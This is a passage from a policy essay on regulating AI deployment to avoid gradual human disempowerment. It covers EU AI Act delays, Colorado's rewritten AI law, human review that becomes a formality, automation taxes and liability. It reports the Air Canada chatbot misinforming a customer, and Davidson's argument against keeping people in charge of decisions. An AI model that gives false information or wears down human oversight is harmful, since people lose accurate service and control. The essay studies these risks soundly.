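Article 26 was due to apply from August 2026. In July, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed above, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation also relaxed a duty already in force, so firms now have to support their staff's understanding of AI but no longer have to ensure it.

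If a system is already in use when the duties begin, they apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Suppose that in November 2027 a retailer installs a tool that ranks job applicants, and a year later it dismisses the recruiters who checked the rankings. Because the tool's design is the same, the retailer might still have none of the new duties, although people now have much less say in whom it hires.

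### Colorado's two laws

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States in 2024. It would have required deployers to manage the risk of discrimination by algorithms and assess their systems every year. On 9 April 2026, Elon Musk's xAI sued to block it, arguing among other things that it restricted free speech and regulated conduct outside Colorado. The federal Justice Department joined the case, objecting that the law allowed discrimination meant to increase diversity, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026).

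Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that xAI and the state then jointly asked for a delay. The court barred the state's attorney general from enforcing the law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction. In May, before the law took effect, Colorado repealed and replaced it. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) lists the requirements Colorado dropped, including the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programme and the annual assessments.

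The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, mainly gives rights to the person affected. It applies when an automated system materially influences a decision about someone's job, education, home, credit, insurance, health care or public benefits. The firm must give notice that it uses the system. If the decision goes against the person, the firm has 30 days to explain the system's part in it, and the person can correct false data and ask for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to change the decision, and must examine the evidence and not default to the system's output.

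However, a firm has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) explains that rules adopted on 19 November list factors to consider, such as the possible harm, the cost of a review and the availability of qualified staff. A firm that refuses a review must justify the refusal with specific evidence. But if lenders stop training loan officers, qualified reviewers will become scarce and such evidence will be easier to produce. The duty could therefore weaken as firms replace more people.

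The Automated Decision-Making Technology Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. He also complained that the state had not estimated the cost of compliance.

Only the attorney general can enforce these duties, usually after giving the firm 60 days to correct the problem. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first budget year and assumed the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. The court order still applies. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general cannot enforce the duties until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

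### Layoff notices and federal pressure

Since 1 October, Connecticut's new AI law has required employers to say in their official layoff notices whether AI or another technological change was involved (Mills, 2026, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*). Employers also cannot defend themselves against a discrimination claim by arguing that an automated system made the decision. More detailed disclosures about automated employment decisions will follow in October 2027. New York City began enforcing a law on bias audits of hiring tools in 2023, and an Illinois ban on discriminatory uses of AI in employment took effect in January 2026.

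Connecticut's notices should produce better data than company press releases, but they will miss many lost jobs. Under federal law, employers generally have to file a notice only if they have at least 100 employees and lay off at least 50 people at one site. A retailer that dismisses 40 refund clerks doesn't have to file one. Neither does a call centre that shrinks by not replacing people who leave, which has so far been more common than layoffs.

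The federal government has tried to limit state AI laws for more than a year. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on them from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge such laws in court and withholding some broadband funds from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules override laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. None of these moves is a statute, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

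The leading bill in the House, the FRONTIER Act, would limit what states can require of AI developers but would not change state rules for firms that deploy AI. One of its sponsors is rewriting it so that stricter state laws would remain in force. In November, governors of both parties asked Congress to preserve states' authority to protect workers, according to PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework*.

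Industry groups want a single national standard. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) cites CCIA's estimate that overriding state laws would benefit the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly from taxes on the growth that faster AI adoption would bring. The figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions, but if it is roughly right, state laws slow adoption considerably.

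### What the laws cover at one retailer

The table applies the EU's high-risk duties and Colorado's new law to six ways in which a retailer might use AI.

| What the AI system does | EU high-risk duties | Colorado's new law |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Gives the best-rated workers the best shifts | Yes | Probably, if it affects their pay |
| Chooses which clerks to dismiss | Yes | Yes |
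| Decides which customers get store credit | Yes | Yes |
| Settles refund claims | No | No |
| Takes over the work of the whole refund desk | No | No |

The last two uses have the most effect on how much people decide at the retailer, and neither law covers them. Both laws protect people from unfair decisions about them as individuals, such as when a biased score selects someone for dismissal. If the retailer closes the entire desk because software is cheaper, no system has judged any clerk individually, so this protection doesn't apply.

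Yusifli, a doctoral researcher who studied the AI Act's employment rules, argues that the Act's product-safety approach doesn't address the unequal power of employers and workers. A safe product can still remove workers' bargaining power. Article 26 of the Act also explicitly preserves a firm's freedom to organize its own resources for human oversight. A 2024 EU directive on platform work, such as ride-hailing, is stricter and allows only a person to decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

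Adding refunds to the list wouldn't fully solve the problem, because a rule about single decisions doesn't limit how many decisions AI systems make. In the earlier example of imitation, the share of claims that people decide fell from 92% to 28% over ten years, even though every refund could have been fair and lawful. Environmental lawmakers faced a similar problem when a city's air got worse although each car met the exhaust standard, and they added limits on the total pollution in the air. A comparable rule for AI might require people to decide at least a fifth of an industry's disputed claims. But a retailer could meet that quota with its smallest claims, so the rule would also have to specify which decisions count.

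### When human review becomes a formality

Lawmakers know that a person can approve decisions without really making them. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, describes a ride-hailing platform where humans formally oversee pay but appeals rarely change anything. The Commission classifies this system as high-risk. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* reports that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk even if a manager makes the final decision, as long as the system's output heavily influences the result.

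A firm therefore can't escape the EU's duties by having a person sign off on the system's decisions. But once the duties apply, it could assign a competent, trained overseer and still give that person so many cases that they approve nearly everything, because Article 26 doesn't specify how much time a case should get. Colorado's definition is better because it requires the reviewer not to default to the system's output.

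Even this definition is hard to enforce. Suppose reviewers change only 0.1% of a system's decisions. That may be exactly right if the system is wrong in 0.1% of cases, but if it is wrong in 2%, they catch at most one error in 20. To tell which is happening, the regulator could have independent experts decide a sample of cases again, or plant errors, as in the earlier test of refund clerks.

Human review of automated decisions may work well and still preserve very little human influence. Suppose a lender receives 100,000 applications a year and its system rejects 30,000. If one in 20 rejected applicants asks for a review, people look at 1,500 cases. At half an hour each, this takes 750 hours, or less than half of one full-time job. Having people decide every application at the same pace would take about 28 full-time staff. The 1,500 applicants would be treated more fairly, but software alone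 would still decide 98.5% of cases.

### Taxes on labour, software and computing

Taxes could influence whether firms use people or machines, without the state inspecting each decision. The economists Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%. The rate on software and equipment was about 10% in the 2010s and fell to about 5% after the 2017 tax reform, partly because firms could deduct the full cost of a machine in the year they bought it. The economists concluded that this gap encouraged too much automation, and that better-balanced taxes would raise employment by about 4%.

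These rates predate today's AI systems. The full first-year deduction began to shrink in 2023, but a 2025 law restored it permanently, so the rate on equipment is probably close to its 2018 level again. A retailer that rents its AI system has less use for this deduction, since it can already deduct rental fees as it does wages. But wages are also subject to payroll and income taxes, and no similar taxes apply to the work of a rented model.

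Suppose a retailer could hire a clerk to do a job for $40,000 or use software to do it for $45,000. If taxes add 30% to the cost of the clerk and 5% to the cost of the software, the retailer would pay $52,000 for the clerk or $47,250 for the software. The retailer chooses the software even though it costs more before tax. Equal tax rates would reverse the decision and leave society better off.

However, equal rates affect the decision only when the two costs are close. In this example, the tax gap changes the decision if the software costs between $40,000 and about $49,500 before tax. If it costs $5,000, the retailer will automate under either system, and only a very large extra tax on automation would prevent that.

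A tax on computing has the same difficulty. If a firm pays a clerk $3 to settle a claim that an AI system can settle with five cents of computing, a tax that doubled the price of computing would raise the AI system's cost to ten cents. The price would have to rise 60-fold before the AI system cost as much as the clerk. Such a tax would also make medical research more expensive and encourage developers to build data centres abroad. It would be more useful for raising money than for keeping people in work.

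Moving taxes from labour to AI would help firms keep employing people, but it would also make the state less dependent on workers' taxes. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for tax revenue, the reform could reduce people's influence over the state while protecting their influence as employees.

### Who pays when a deployer's system causes harm

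Liability makes a firm pay for harm after it happens, which should encourage the firm to be careful beforehand. Air Canada tried to avoid liability by suggesting that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had misinformed a man about claiming a discount after a death in his family. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument and ordered it to pay him about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

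When one company builds an AI system and another uses it, Colorado's new law divides liability for discrimination between them according to fault. If a court awards $100,000 to a rejected job applicant and finds the developer 30% at fault, the developer's share is $30,000 and the employer's is $70,000. If the employer used the tool for something the developer didn't intend, the developer owes nothing under this provision. Contracts that shift one party's share to the other are generally void, so a large developer generally can't make small customers pay for its mistakes.

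The EU's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product, so a developer can be liable for injury or property damage caused by a defect even if the developer was not careless. A deployer's liability depends mostly on national law, which usually requires the victim to prove fault.

Mint's column on models that learn in use proposes nearly the reverse. It compares a developer to an electricity company, whose responsibility ends at the meter. The developer would have to build safeguards that survive further learning, but the deployer would then be strictly liable, paying for any harm however careful it had been. This makes sense if the deployer controls what the model learns. But nobody can yet inspect what a model has learned as reliably as an electrician can check a household's wiring. The insurance agent in Wilf-Townsend's example, who unintentionally taught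 a tool to discriminate, would pay for a fault that only the developer might have known how to find.

Strict liability could make firms keep human reviewers where mistakes are expensive. But it would do little about gradual disempowerment, because courts compensate people for specific losses. A clerk lawfully replaced by software has no claim, and a citizen can't sue ten thousand companies for each slightly reducing the public's influence.

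### Rivals outside the rules

Common rules must cover every firm that sells in the same market to stop firms from gaining an advantage by dropping human review. Colorado's law applies to firms doing business in the state, and the AI Act can apply to a foreign deployer if people use its system's output in the EU. A bank therefore can't avoid the Act simply by scoring EU borrowers from a server in another country.

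Such wide reach is easier to challenge in the United States. xAI argued that Colorado's first law was unconstitutional partly because it could apply to a system that affected a single resident, wherever the company had developed or used it. If courts accepted that argument, states might be able to protect their residents only by putting local firms at a disadvantage. The technology lobbyist Matt Schruers also warned at a debate that conflicting state rules are especially expensive for small companies and could make some of them leave a state (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

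A tax on automation needs a different kind of border measure. The EU already charges importers for the carbon emitted in making goods such as steel and cement, so that its own producers don't lose business to foreign ones that pay nothing to pollute. A country could similarly charge importers for automation that it taxes at home. But officials can estimate the emissions from a tonne of steel much more easily than they can find out how a foreign insurer divided its work between people and software. An import charge also doesn't help domestic firms compete abroad against firms that automate untaxed, unless the government refunds the tax on exports. In industries that sell worldwide, countries would probably need common rules to keep people involved without losing business.

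### The cost of keeping people in charge

Davidson questions whether these duties are desirable even if they work. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he objects that many of the proposals in *Gradual Disempowerment* would prevent AI from replacing people even after strong evidence that it was aligned. He argues that people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks that once AI systems are much more capable, letting people make the big decisions would be like leaving those decisions to a ten-year-old.

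Suppose a benefits office decides 100,000 claims a year, and its staff get 6% of them wrong while an aligned AI system would get 2% wrong. Keeping the staff in charge means 4,000 more wrong decisions a year, many of them hurting people who badly need the money. Lawmakers who require human decisions should be able to justify those extra errors.

Another reason to keep people, besides accuracy, is that they can refuse an order. This safeguard matters much more in the police, the army, the courts and the tax office than on a refund desk. A law could let these institutions use AI systems for ordinary cases but require them to keep enough trained people to take over if the systems failed or someone misused them. This would probably cost less than having a person approve every decision.

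Davidson also thinks society can mostly wait. Gradual disempowerment would by definition be slow, so people would understand it better as it developed and could use AI to help them respond. Waiting would also keep governments from writing rules for problems that never appear. But the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its main duties for deployers will begin in December 2027 at the earliest, more than six and a half years later.
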